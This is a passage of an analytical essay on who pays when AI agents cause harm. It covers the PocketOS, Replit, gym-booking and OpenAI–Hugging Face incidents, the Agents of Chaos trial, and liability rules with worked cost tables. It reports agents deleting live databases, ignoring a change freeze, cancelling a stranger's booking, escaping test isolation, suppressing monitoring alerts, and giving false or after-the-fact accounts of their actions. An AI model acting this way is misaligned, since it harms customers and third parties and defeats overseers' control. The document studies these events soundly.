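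2. Preserve the data and the logs. The retailer asks the vendor to suspend any permanent deletion and copies the damaged records before restoring anything. It then writes to the vendor, the host and, through the host, the model provider, naming the account, the run and the dates, and asks each to keep what it has. The retailer's insurer should hear at the same time, because many policies require prompt notice.

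3. Rebuild the sequence. An investigator joins the firms' logs and checks them against the data. The agent's own explanation can suggest where to look, but a model writes it after the event and it may be wrong.

4. Ask at each step which firm could have prevented the loss. The answer should include how the firm could have done so, what that would have cost and what the firm knew at the time. More than one firm will usually qualify.

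5. Apply the contracts and the law. If the retailer reads its contract first and finds that it is "responsible for all actions", it may give up before learning that the host skipped an approval it had promised.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. In April 2026 it used Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and stored its data with the cloud company Railway. PocketOS was the customer, Cursor the agent host, Anthropic the model provider and Railway the application vendor. The rental companies were PocketOS's own customers and had no part in choosing Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

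PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the accident. On Friday, April 24, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the software used for testing. It ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every action in the company's account. The agent then deleted the live database in nine seconds with a single request to Railway.

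Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Crane doesn't mention revoking the token in his post. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

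In the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane's Sunday announcement that Cooper had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed the 30 minutes, counting from when he and Crane connected.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation on Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up backups. But the agent's request had also marked PocketOS's ordinary backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane had read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so he had good reason to think the data was lost.

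Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by action, environment or resource, and that PocketOS would never have stored this one if it had known what the token could do. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab added that Railway also offers OAuth, with finer permissions, for outside programs. PocketOS's token had the widest access. Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed.

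Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped. PocketOS needed the token to manage web domains, so the token probably needed access to its live environment. Unless Railway could also restrict a project token to particular actions, the agent could still have used it to delete the live volume.

### What the agent's "confession" proves

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane treats this as the agent "on the record", and most of the coverage repeated it.

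The agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible account from whatever is in the conversation, including the accusation. The messages the agent wrote before the deletion would be much better evidence. If they contained an assumption about staging, the confession would be accurate on that point; otherwise, the agent may have supplied the reason afterwards. Crane published the deletion command and the confession, but not those earlier messages.

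He also doesn't mention whether anyone at PocketOS had let Cursor run commands without approval. That setting could shift much of the fault. If Cursor should have stopped for approval and didn't, its safeguard failed, but if an employee had switched approvals off, PocketOS had accepted more of the risk. Crane did say that PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into its project, but these were instructions to the model, and no program enforced them.

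Neither Cursor, which ran the agent, nor Anthropic, which trained the model, appears to have publicly explained its part in the incident. ABC asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either by the time Railway recovered the data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

### Which firm could have prevented the loss

| Point in the sequence | Who could have acted | What would have helped |
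|---|---|---|
| PocketOS stores the token in a file | PocketOS | Keeping it where the agent could not read it |
| The token allows every action | Railway | Showing the token's powers when the customer creates it, and limiting them by action |
| The model chooses to delete a volume | Anthropic | Training it to stop and ask when a login fails |
| The agent sends the command | Cursor | Blocking deletions until a person approves them |
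| Railway deletes the volume at once | Railway | A delay during which the customer can undo the deletion |
| PocketOS can find only an old backup | Railway and PocketOS | Telling the customer about the disaster backups; keeping a recent copy with another company |

All four firms appear in the table, so the test alone does not settle who was at fault. Comparing the effort each precaution required also helps. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used, which Cooper called a "legacy endpoint", deleted volumes immediately. Railway added the delay to that interface within days, so the change presumably took little effort. The delay would have protected PocketOS whether the mistake came from an agent, an employee or a faulty script.

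That makes Railway's omission the easiest to criticise, although Railway did not start the deletion. Cursor had the last chance to stop the command before it left PocketOS's machine. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, described guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy live systems. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup elsewhere, which would have limited the loss whatever the other firms did. Anthropic's share of the fault is the hardest to judge, because nobody has published what input the model received or how often it behaves this way in similar situations.

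Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, which puts the fault mostly with PocketOS. Crane called the accident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and said he would write separately about the model's responsibility. Each description is accurate but incomplete, and plays down what its author could have done.

### Who bore the loss

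PocketOS and the rental companies bore the immediate loss, mainly in staff time and disruption that Saturday. Some newer customers' accounts were missing from the restored database while Stripe continued to bill them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out, though the later recovery presumably made it easier. Railway bore the cost of recovering the data. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit or compensation appears to have been reported.

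If PocketOS did make a claim, it would begin with what each firm had promised. "Can stop" is weaker than "will stop", so Cursor could argue that its documentation described an available feature and guaranteed nothing. Railway advertised backups, and it did eventually restore them. The next issue would be any liability caps. The rental companies' simplest claim would be against PocketOS under their own subscriptions, so PocketOS could have to pay them for an accident that had harmed it too.

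American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to a safety measure that the defendant added after the accident, such as Railway's repair, because allowing this would discourage repairs. But the dashboard's 48-hour delay existed before the accident, so a lawyer could use it to show that Railway knew how to protect a deletion and had left one route unprotected.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product notice dated May 1, confirms that deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, and gives the PocketOS accident as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens.

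The new delay has already confused at least one user. In the Railway support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that deletions reported as successful had no effect, since the volumes still appeared in the list, and kept repeating the command. The volumes were in the 48-hour window, and Railway had emailed a link for restoring them. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more drastic way to delete the data, so a vendor that adds a delay should also label the data as awaiting deletion.

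### Replit's simpler case

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted a live database that held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. He tried anyway and recovered the data.

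Replit ran the agent and hosted the database, so it was both agent host and application vendor. Lemkin had one firm to complain to, and that firm could not blame another company's interface or token. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised a review. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode that let the agent plan but not make changes.

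Masad did more than Replit's published terms seem to require, since Replit accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of its output. But a refund of subscription fees costs little compared with a lost database. Because Lemkin's data was recoverable, the incident didn't show whether Replit would have covered the loss itself.

Like PocketOS's project rules, Lemkin's freeze was only text for a model to read.

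### A stranger's place in a gym class

The Australian booking case differs because the agent's user got what he wanted and someone else lost out. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, a BBC report (Tidy, 2026), identifies the user as Andrew Bird of Melbourne and draws on his blog. Sharma notes that Bird works for an Australian AI company, so he was better placed than most people to understand what an agent might do.

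Sharma stresses that Bird never asked the agent to remove anyone. But Bird had asked whether it could move him up the waiting list, and the usual ways to move up a full list are to wait or to displace someone. A human assistant would probably have understood that the request did not permit cancelling a stranger's place, but the agent evidently took the missing permission check to mean that it was allowed to.

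In *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, Gupta (2026) presents the flaw in the booking software as a gap that many small businesses share. If so, gyms and salons that rent their booking software can't be expected to find such flaws. The developer could have prevented this one with a single check that the person cancelling a booking is the person who holds it.

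Bird's share of the fault depends on his exact words, the limits he set and whether he could have stopped the agent before it acted. The agent's developers and Anthropic may also share it, because an agent that finds a way to cancel other people's bookings could report the flaw instead of testing it on a real person.

The gym's server log would settle most of the factual questions, since it should show which account cancelled the booking, when, and whether the agent changed anyone else's. Public reports rely mainly on Bird and on messages from his agent, so the details of the break-in remain allegations. The gym-goer's loss was too small for anyone to sue over, but the same flaw in a hospital's appointment system could cause someone to miss an operation.

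### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had trained the models, designed the test and run the agents, and no outside customer had given the agents a task. OpenAI therefore filled every role except that of the firm whose systems the agents entered.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises both companies' accounts. OpenAI acknowledged in a report of August 26 that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, which is consistent with Hugging Face's account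 only if OpenAI meant its own customers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he formally demanded information at the end of that month. A state investigator can demand evidence before filing a case. A company that loses money because of an agent can ask other firms to keep their logs, but it normally has to sue before it can force them to hand anything over.

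Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, and it also names OpenAI Group PBC, the company's commercial arm. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta makes these main allegations:

- OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, which made the intrusion "entirely foreseeable".
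- Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.
- OpenAI misled its customers and the public by describing its tests as closely monitored and securely isolated.
- OpenAI has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts this with 27 incidents that the company had disclosed publicly.
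- OpenAI obstructed the investigation by supplying mostly public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

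The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law requires Bonta to determine which of several firms caused the intrusion, because OpenAI controlled the whole test. The parties will probably argue about what OpenAI could foresee, what it told the public and whether risky testing can be a public nuisance.

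Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, along with penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, and the orders would probably matter more to it. The penalties could be enormous if the judge instead counted every person a misleading statement reached.

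None of this would directly pay for Hugging Face's investigation and repairs, because Bonta does not seek damages for the company. To recover those costs, Hugging Face would have to reach an agreement with OpenAI or bring its own claim. The allegations are unproven. The lawsuit was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, and no ruling or formal answer from OpenAI appears to have been reported.

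Every investigation of this kind should check whether the agent could have altered the host's logs. Boone notes that Bonta cites an OpenAI disclosure from October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. It is safest to store the logs where the agent can't write to them, and to compare them with records from the firm whose system it entered.

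### What *Agents of Chaos* adds

News stories leave out facts that an investigator would need, such as the exact instruction given to the agent. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper on a two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, describes eleven cases in detail. The researchers knew who had asked for what because they had made the requests themselves.

In one case, a researcher emailed an agent a secret and asked it to keep the secret from the agent's owner. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message. Under pressure, it wiped its whole local email set-up, and the owner lost a working email system. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server.

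In another case, a researcher changed their chat name to match the owner's. The agent detected the impersonation in the channel where it already had the owner's account number, but in a new private channel it accepted the researcher's orders to delete its files and hand over control. A rule that checked the account number in every channel would have stopped this, so the developers of the agent software could have prevented it more easily than the owner.

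Even with these facts, Shapira and colleagues could not assign the fault in the email case to one party. They considered the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access rules, the developers who let the agent run any command, and the model provider. Better logs would not have resolved this, because the remaining disagreement is about what each party should have done. Firms can settle some of it beforehand by writing down who must check identity and who must approve a deletion.

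The trial can't show which safeguard would have worked best, because the researchers did not repeat the same attack with one safeguard added at a time. That would have been the natural way to test the answers to step 4. The agents also worked without the contracts, budgets and separate vendors that complicate a business dispute.

### Comparing the incidents

| Incident | Immediate cause | Missing safeguard | Who bore the loss | Remedy |
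|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | The agent deleted a live volume with a token it had found | A delay on deletions, a narrower token and an enforced approval | PocketOS and the rental companies; Railway did the recovery | Railway restored the data and added a 48-hour delay |
| Replit, 2025 | The agent changed a live database after Lemkin told it to stop | Separate test and live databases | Lemkin, in lost time; Replit offered a refund | Lemkin restored the data and Replit separated the databases |
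| Gym booking, 2026 | The agent cancelled a stranger's place | A check on who may cancel a booking | The displaced gym-goer | No compensation reported |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's test agents left their isolated environment | Secure isolation and working monitoring | Hugging Face, at least at first | OpenAI tightened its tests; California wants court orders and penalties |
| *Agents of Chaos* email case, 2026 | The agent obeyed someone other than its owner | A check on who may give orders | The agent's owner | None needed, since it was a test |

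The table has more information about repairs than about payment. In the two deletion cases the data survived, so no one had to decide who would pay for the largest potential loss. No court has divided the fault in any of these incidents, so it is unclear from them whether courts would enforce the liability caps and disclaimers in standard terms.

They also can't show how often agents cause such accidents. Crane lists several earlier complaints about Cursor and calls the pattern clear. The complaints are a good reason to ask Cursor questions, but without knowing how many tasks its agents completed safely, nobody can tell whether Cursor is more dangerous than its competitors. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent in Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, so Cursor's customers are not the only ones with this problem.

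Sudden and complete losses get more publicity than other errors. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an accident that anyone can understand from the headline. An agent that merges a father's and son's records doesn't get that kind of attention, although the merge may do more harm. Publicity can also change the outcome. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time of ABC's report, and Railway found his data soon after its chief executive became involved. A small firm with no audience might have waited longer or given up.

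Early accounts contain errors that later readers may not notice. Crane's post quotes a reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. ABC's article once calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", as if the host and the vendor were one firm. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports the deletion of all backups and significant data loss. Anyone who counted losses from that summary would include data that PocketOS recovered.

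The retailer can make its own incident report more useful than most of these accounts by including the approval settings and the permissions of every token the agent could reach, along with the logs. Six months later, the retailer should add the accident's final cost and who paid it.

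## Choosing a rule for who should pay

In October 2026, members of Congress proposed two different rules for who should pay when AI causes harm, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it hadn't reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. The draft CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

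### The case for charging each party

The simplest rule makes the customer pay. The retailer chose to use an agent, decides how much access to grant and keeps the savings when the work goes well. But it may not be able to see the mistakes it is supposed to prevent. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers products in which one instruction starts a team of other agents that the user cannot observe. It argues that a developer who designs a product this way can't escape liability by blaming the user for not intervening.

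The host runs the agent and is the last firm that can stop an action before it reaches the vendor. In that respect it resembles an employer, but the comparison is weak because software has no legal duties to breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses giving agents such duties, partly to solve this problem, though a law that made the host pay would be more direct.

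Supporters of charging the model provider point to its profits, its control over training, and its ability to spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking revenue from AI. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside an AI lab.

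The institute's model bill applies only to disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so it covers much less than a reader would expect from that argument. The retailer's $60,000 accident would have to happen to almost 17,000 retailers within a year to reach $1 billion, and even then mistaken refunds might not count as property damage.

Lawmakers could instead make each party pay for failures in the layer it controls. The host would pay for a missing approval, the vendor for a merge that nobody can reverse, the provider for a model that ignores instructions and the retailer for a careless request. This seems the fairest rule, but someone has to decide how much each failure contributed to the harm. A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

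Juries may adjust those shares to get the result they want. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by Best and Donohue on states where victims who are mostly at fault recover nothing. Juries there were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% than juries in states without that cut-off.

### Finding the cheapest prevention

The economic test, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, assigns the loss to the party that can avoid it at the lowest cost. Suppose the retailer's $60,000 accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $1,200. The host can cut the chance to 0.5% by adding an approval step for $200 a year. The vendor can reduce the loss from an accident to $15,000 by adding an undo function for $50. The model provider can halve the chance of an accident by retraining its model for $800.

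| Precautions | Yearly chance | Loss per accident | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $60,000 | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Approval step | 0.5% | $60,000 | $300 | $200 | $500 |
| Undo function | 2% | $15,000 | $300 | $50 | $350 |
| Approval and undo | 0.5% | $15,000 | $75 | $250 | $325 |
| Retraining | 1% | $60,000 | $600 | $800 | $1,400 |
| All three | 0.25% | $15,000 | $37.50 | $1,050 | $1,087.50 |

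Using both the approval step and the undo function gives the lowest total cost, counting expected losses. Once the vendor has added the undo function, the approval step costs $200 and prevents another $225 in expected losses, so it is only just worthwhile. Retraining is never worth its cost, because it saves at most $600.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how many customers share its cost. If it costs $8 million a year and helps 10,000 customers, each one's share is $800. With a million customers, the share falls to $8, and retraining would be worthwhile even with both other precautions in place. A provider should therefore have more responsibility for faults that affect every host than for one retailer's unusual records.

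The next table shows what each party would do if it considered only its own costs and made no deals with the others.

| Who bears the loss | Precaution it would take | Yearly total for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | None of the three | $1,200 |
| Host | Approval step | $500 |
| Vendor | Undo function | $350 |
| Model provider | None, since retraining costs too much | $1,200 |
| Host and vendor, each for the loss its own omission adds | Approval step and undo function | $325 |

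A rule that makes one firm liable for all losses can leave a worthwhile precaution untaken. If the host alone pays for losses, the vendor has no reason to spend $50 on an undo function, and everyone together is $175 a year worse off than necessary. The host could offer the vendor the $50, but the two may have no contract. The retailer could pay for both precautions, but only if the firms sold them separately.

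A liability cap can also remove the host's incentive to add the approval step. Suppose the law makes the host pay, but the host's contract caps each claim at $12,000. Without the step, the host expects to pay $240 a year in claims. With it, the host expects to pay $60 in claims plus $200 for the step itself, so leaving it out saves $20. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a proposal that would stop firms from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

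Charging each firm for its own layer works only if most valid claims succeed. A host that omits the approval step saves $200 but adds $225 to expected losses, so omitting the step is cheaper if the host expects to escape more than one claim in nine. A host could reasonably expect this because automated investigators often misread agents' logs.

Courts could presume fault when a firm should have kept a record and didn't. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Courts can also sometimes infer fault from the accident itself. Anat Lior gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. In that case, a court may not need to examine the software.

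### Strict liability or negligence

American courts sometimes use a similar calculation to decide whether a firm was negligent. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula, under which a firm is careless if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the accident it would prevent, and L is the resulting loss. With the undo function in place, the approval step costs $200 and prevents an expected loss of $225 (1.5% × $15,000). A host that omitted the approval step would therefore be negligent, but a provider that declined to spend $800 on retraining would not.

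If the host and vendor take both worthwhile precautions, neither is negligent, and the remaining $75 a year falls on whoever suffers the accident. Strict liability would move that cost to the host. This change might make little difference to the retailer, because the host would probably add the $75 to its fee. It would matter much more to the younger Daniel Reyes, who bought chocolates and never chose the agent that erased his allergy note.

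Strict liability also gives firms a reason to look for precautions that a court would not think to require. They may stop offering their agents for tasks where accidents are expected to cost more than the agent is worth. Under negligence, a firm that has taken the accepted precautions can ignore the remaining harm to strangers.

IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google. It records several objections, including some members' fear that strict liability would make users careless. In the example, the approval step depends on the retailer's employees reading each request. If they stop reading because the host pays anyway, the step prevents nothing and the yearly total rises from $325 to $550. A deductible would leave the retailer with some reason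 to check.

Members also worried that strict liability would treat careful and careless developers identically. The legal rule would be the same for both, but careless developers would expect to pay more. With the undo function in place, a strictly liable host expects to pay $75 a year if it has the approval step and $300 if it doesn't. A more serious concern is that harm from a general-purpose agent could spread widely, and firms may refuse to accept unlimited risk.

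The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful, so legislatures would probably have to do it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, giving firms immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Firms might then report their agents' failures more openly, but an injured stranger could go uncompensated.

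There is a good case for using both rules. Strict liability suits injuries to strangers, who can't negotiate or choose a safer agent. Negligence and contract suit losses between the retailer and its suppliers, because the retailer can also prevent accidents and has some choice of supplier.

### Certified agents in *Delegation Rights*

Zhang and Xu start with a different question: who should decide whether an agent may use a customer's account. If the vendor can refuse at any time, the customer and host will invest too little in making the agent work well with the vendor's software. If the customer can admit any agent, the host may neglect risks that fall on the vendor or other people. Their certification scheme is meant to avoid both problems.

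In their model, the expected harm, K, falls as the host's investment, i, rises:

K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

ρ₀ is the harm without any investment, and ρ₁ measures how effectively investment reduces it. The retailer's figures can illustrate the formula if ρ₀ is $1,200 and ρ₁ is 0.015 for each dollar. A host that invests $200 reduces the expected harm to $300. A standard of $100 would require it to invest about $733, bringing the yearly total to $833 instead of $500. The host might then decide not to seek certification at all, which would leave the vendor free to refuse its agent.

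Who certifies an agent matters because vendors may compete with the agents they assess. Amazon, for example, knows its own systems best but also has a shopping assistant. Zhang and Xu think government certification might be too slow. They see more promise in independent auditors under public oversight, especially where the vendor has a competing product.

They propose dividing liability on the principle that the party best able to control a risk should be liable for it. They call the host the "agent provider" and the vendor the "platform".

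| Party | Main responsibility | Probable result for the bad merges |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Unsafe automation, exceeding instructions and missing logs | Liable, because its program dropped the dates of birth |
| Vendor | Unfair refusal of certified agents, and careless login or interface security | Not liable merely for lacking an undo function |
| Customer | Deliberate misuse or knowingly overriding warnings | Not liable for a vague request |
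| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review | Liable only if its review was that poor |

Applied literally, this division would again give the vendor no reason to add the $50 undo function. It also omits the model provider unless the provider runs the agent itself. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their model does not produce a unique liability rule, so lawmakers could add the vendor and the model provider without abandoning certification.

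A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would also open online platforms to users' agents. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), it would require those agents to be loyal to their users. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for agents' mistakes among the open questions. The loyalty requirement wouldn't settle who pays if, for example, a loyal agent misunderstands a request for "a good hotel in New York" and books a much more expensive room than the user expected.

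### Burgess's ultimate and final responsibility

Burgess also holds the host responsible, but for a different reason. Under the "Downstream Principle", whoever receives a request or an offer is responsible for accepting it. The host's software receives the model's reply and could reject it, so the software's owner has "ultimate" responsibility for protecting the user and repairing harm to outsiders. The user has "final" responsibility for choosing to use the whole system.

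The principle helps identify the points where someone could have refused a bad merge. But Burgess does not assign shares to ultimate and final responsibility, so a court couldn't use these categories to divide the $60,000. The principle also doesn't account for the cost of refusing. The vendor also received the merge request and could have rejected it, but checking every request might cost far more than adding an undo function. The principle gives no particular reason to add that function, the cheapest precaution in the example, because undoing a merge isn't refusing it.

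Burgess also holds that users who accept a product's terms take on responsibility for using it safely, though not for serious bugs. A host could then shift much of its responsibility to customers by rewriting its terms. Burgess concedes that evidence of negligence could change how responsibility is divided, and that the chain of responsibility in a system of many agents may have no single logical end.

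### Singapore's case of harm that nobody foresaw

IMDA's working group tested the rules on an invented case. Alice asks her agent, made by Company Y, to book a popular class that opens at midnight. She has told it to ask before taking high-impact actions. The document containing her details is stored with a cloud company, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into Z's servers, causing Z further downtime and exposing other people's documents. Some of those people lose money to identity theft. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it would normally have consulted Alice but assumed she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

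A negligence claim could fail at several points. A court might decide that Y's relationship with Z wasn't close enough for Y to owe Z a duty of care. Y might have tested its agent properly, and the break-in might be too remote from an ordinary booking. Making Alice pay wouldn't have prevented the harm, because she had already given the instruction that should have stopped it.

The law usually asks whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. The working group gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other accounts. Its user might not foresee the theft but should foresee that the agent could cause financial losses. Some members went further and argued that firms should accept the risk of surprises because they know agents behave unpredictably. Taken to its limit, that argument would make firms liable for almost anything. The paper warns that foreseeability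 remains a problem unless someone defines the type of harm.

Fewer harms will be unforeseeable as people learn how agents fail, though some will still surprise everyone. IMDA published its case in May 2026, and by August a real agent had exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that negligence claims against users will become more relevant as the dangers become better known.

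For that harm, the economic test can't identify a precaution that someone should have taken. It is better to ask who benefited from the agent and who can spread the cost. If one customer in 10,000 has an accident each year that causes a stranger $40,000 in harm, the host can cover it by charging every customer $4 a year, while the stranger might have to pay the whole $40,000.

The working group considered making one firm compensate victims first and then recover shares from the others. The host is the obvious choice because it runs the agent and holds much of the evidence. Victims would not have to wait while the host pursued a slow and technical case against the other firms. The group also discussed limiting liability by how far the victim is from the agent. A strict limit might allow Z to recover its losses but exclude the people whose documents Z stored, even though they had less chance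 to protect themselves. Capping the amount of liability would be fairer to them.

IMDA's paper makes no specific recommendations. Most members thought existing law could handle many cases, but expected claimants to struggle with proof and cost.

### Providers out of reach and customers without money

Making the host pay first also helps when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Its developer may be abroad, have little money, or charge nothing for the model and so be unable to spread losses through its price. IMDA's paper notes that a provider that supplies a model over a network can cut off a dangerous user, but a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

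The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers of the most powerful open-weight models liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. This requirement would help against a company that wants American customers, but it would do little about a model that thousands of people have already copied.

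The AI LEAD Act would make the developer liable first and keep the deployer as a fallback. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. For agents, lawmakers could reverse that order. The host would pay first, and the provider would contribute if its model was at fault. If the host were insolvent, the victim could seek payment from the provider.

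This arrangement fails when the customer is also the host, as with someone who runs OpenClaw at home. If that person has only $5,000, a $60,000 accident would cost them at most $5,000. If the chance of such an accident is 2% a year, their expected cost is $100 a year, so they have no financial reason to spend $200 on an approval step. A larger bill would not change this.

Compulsory insurance could help if someone checked that people had it. Zhang and Xu suggest that certifiers could require the makers of high-risk agents to buy insurance or deposit a bond before giving the agents protected access. But a home user's agent could avoid that check by looking like an ordinary browser. A stranger's best protection may then be the vendor's own software, which can refuse to let one customer cancel another's booking, no matter who is asking.
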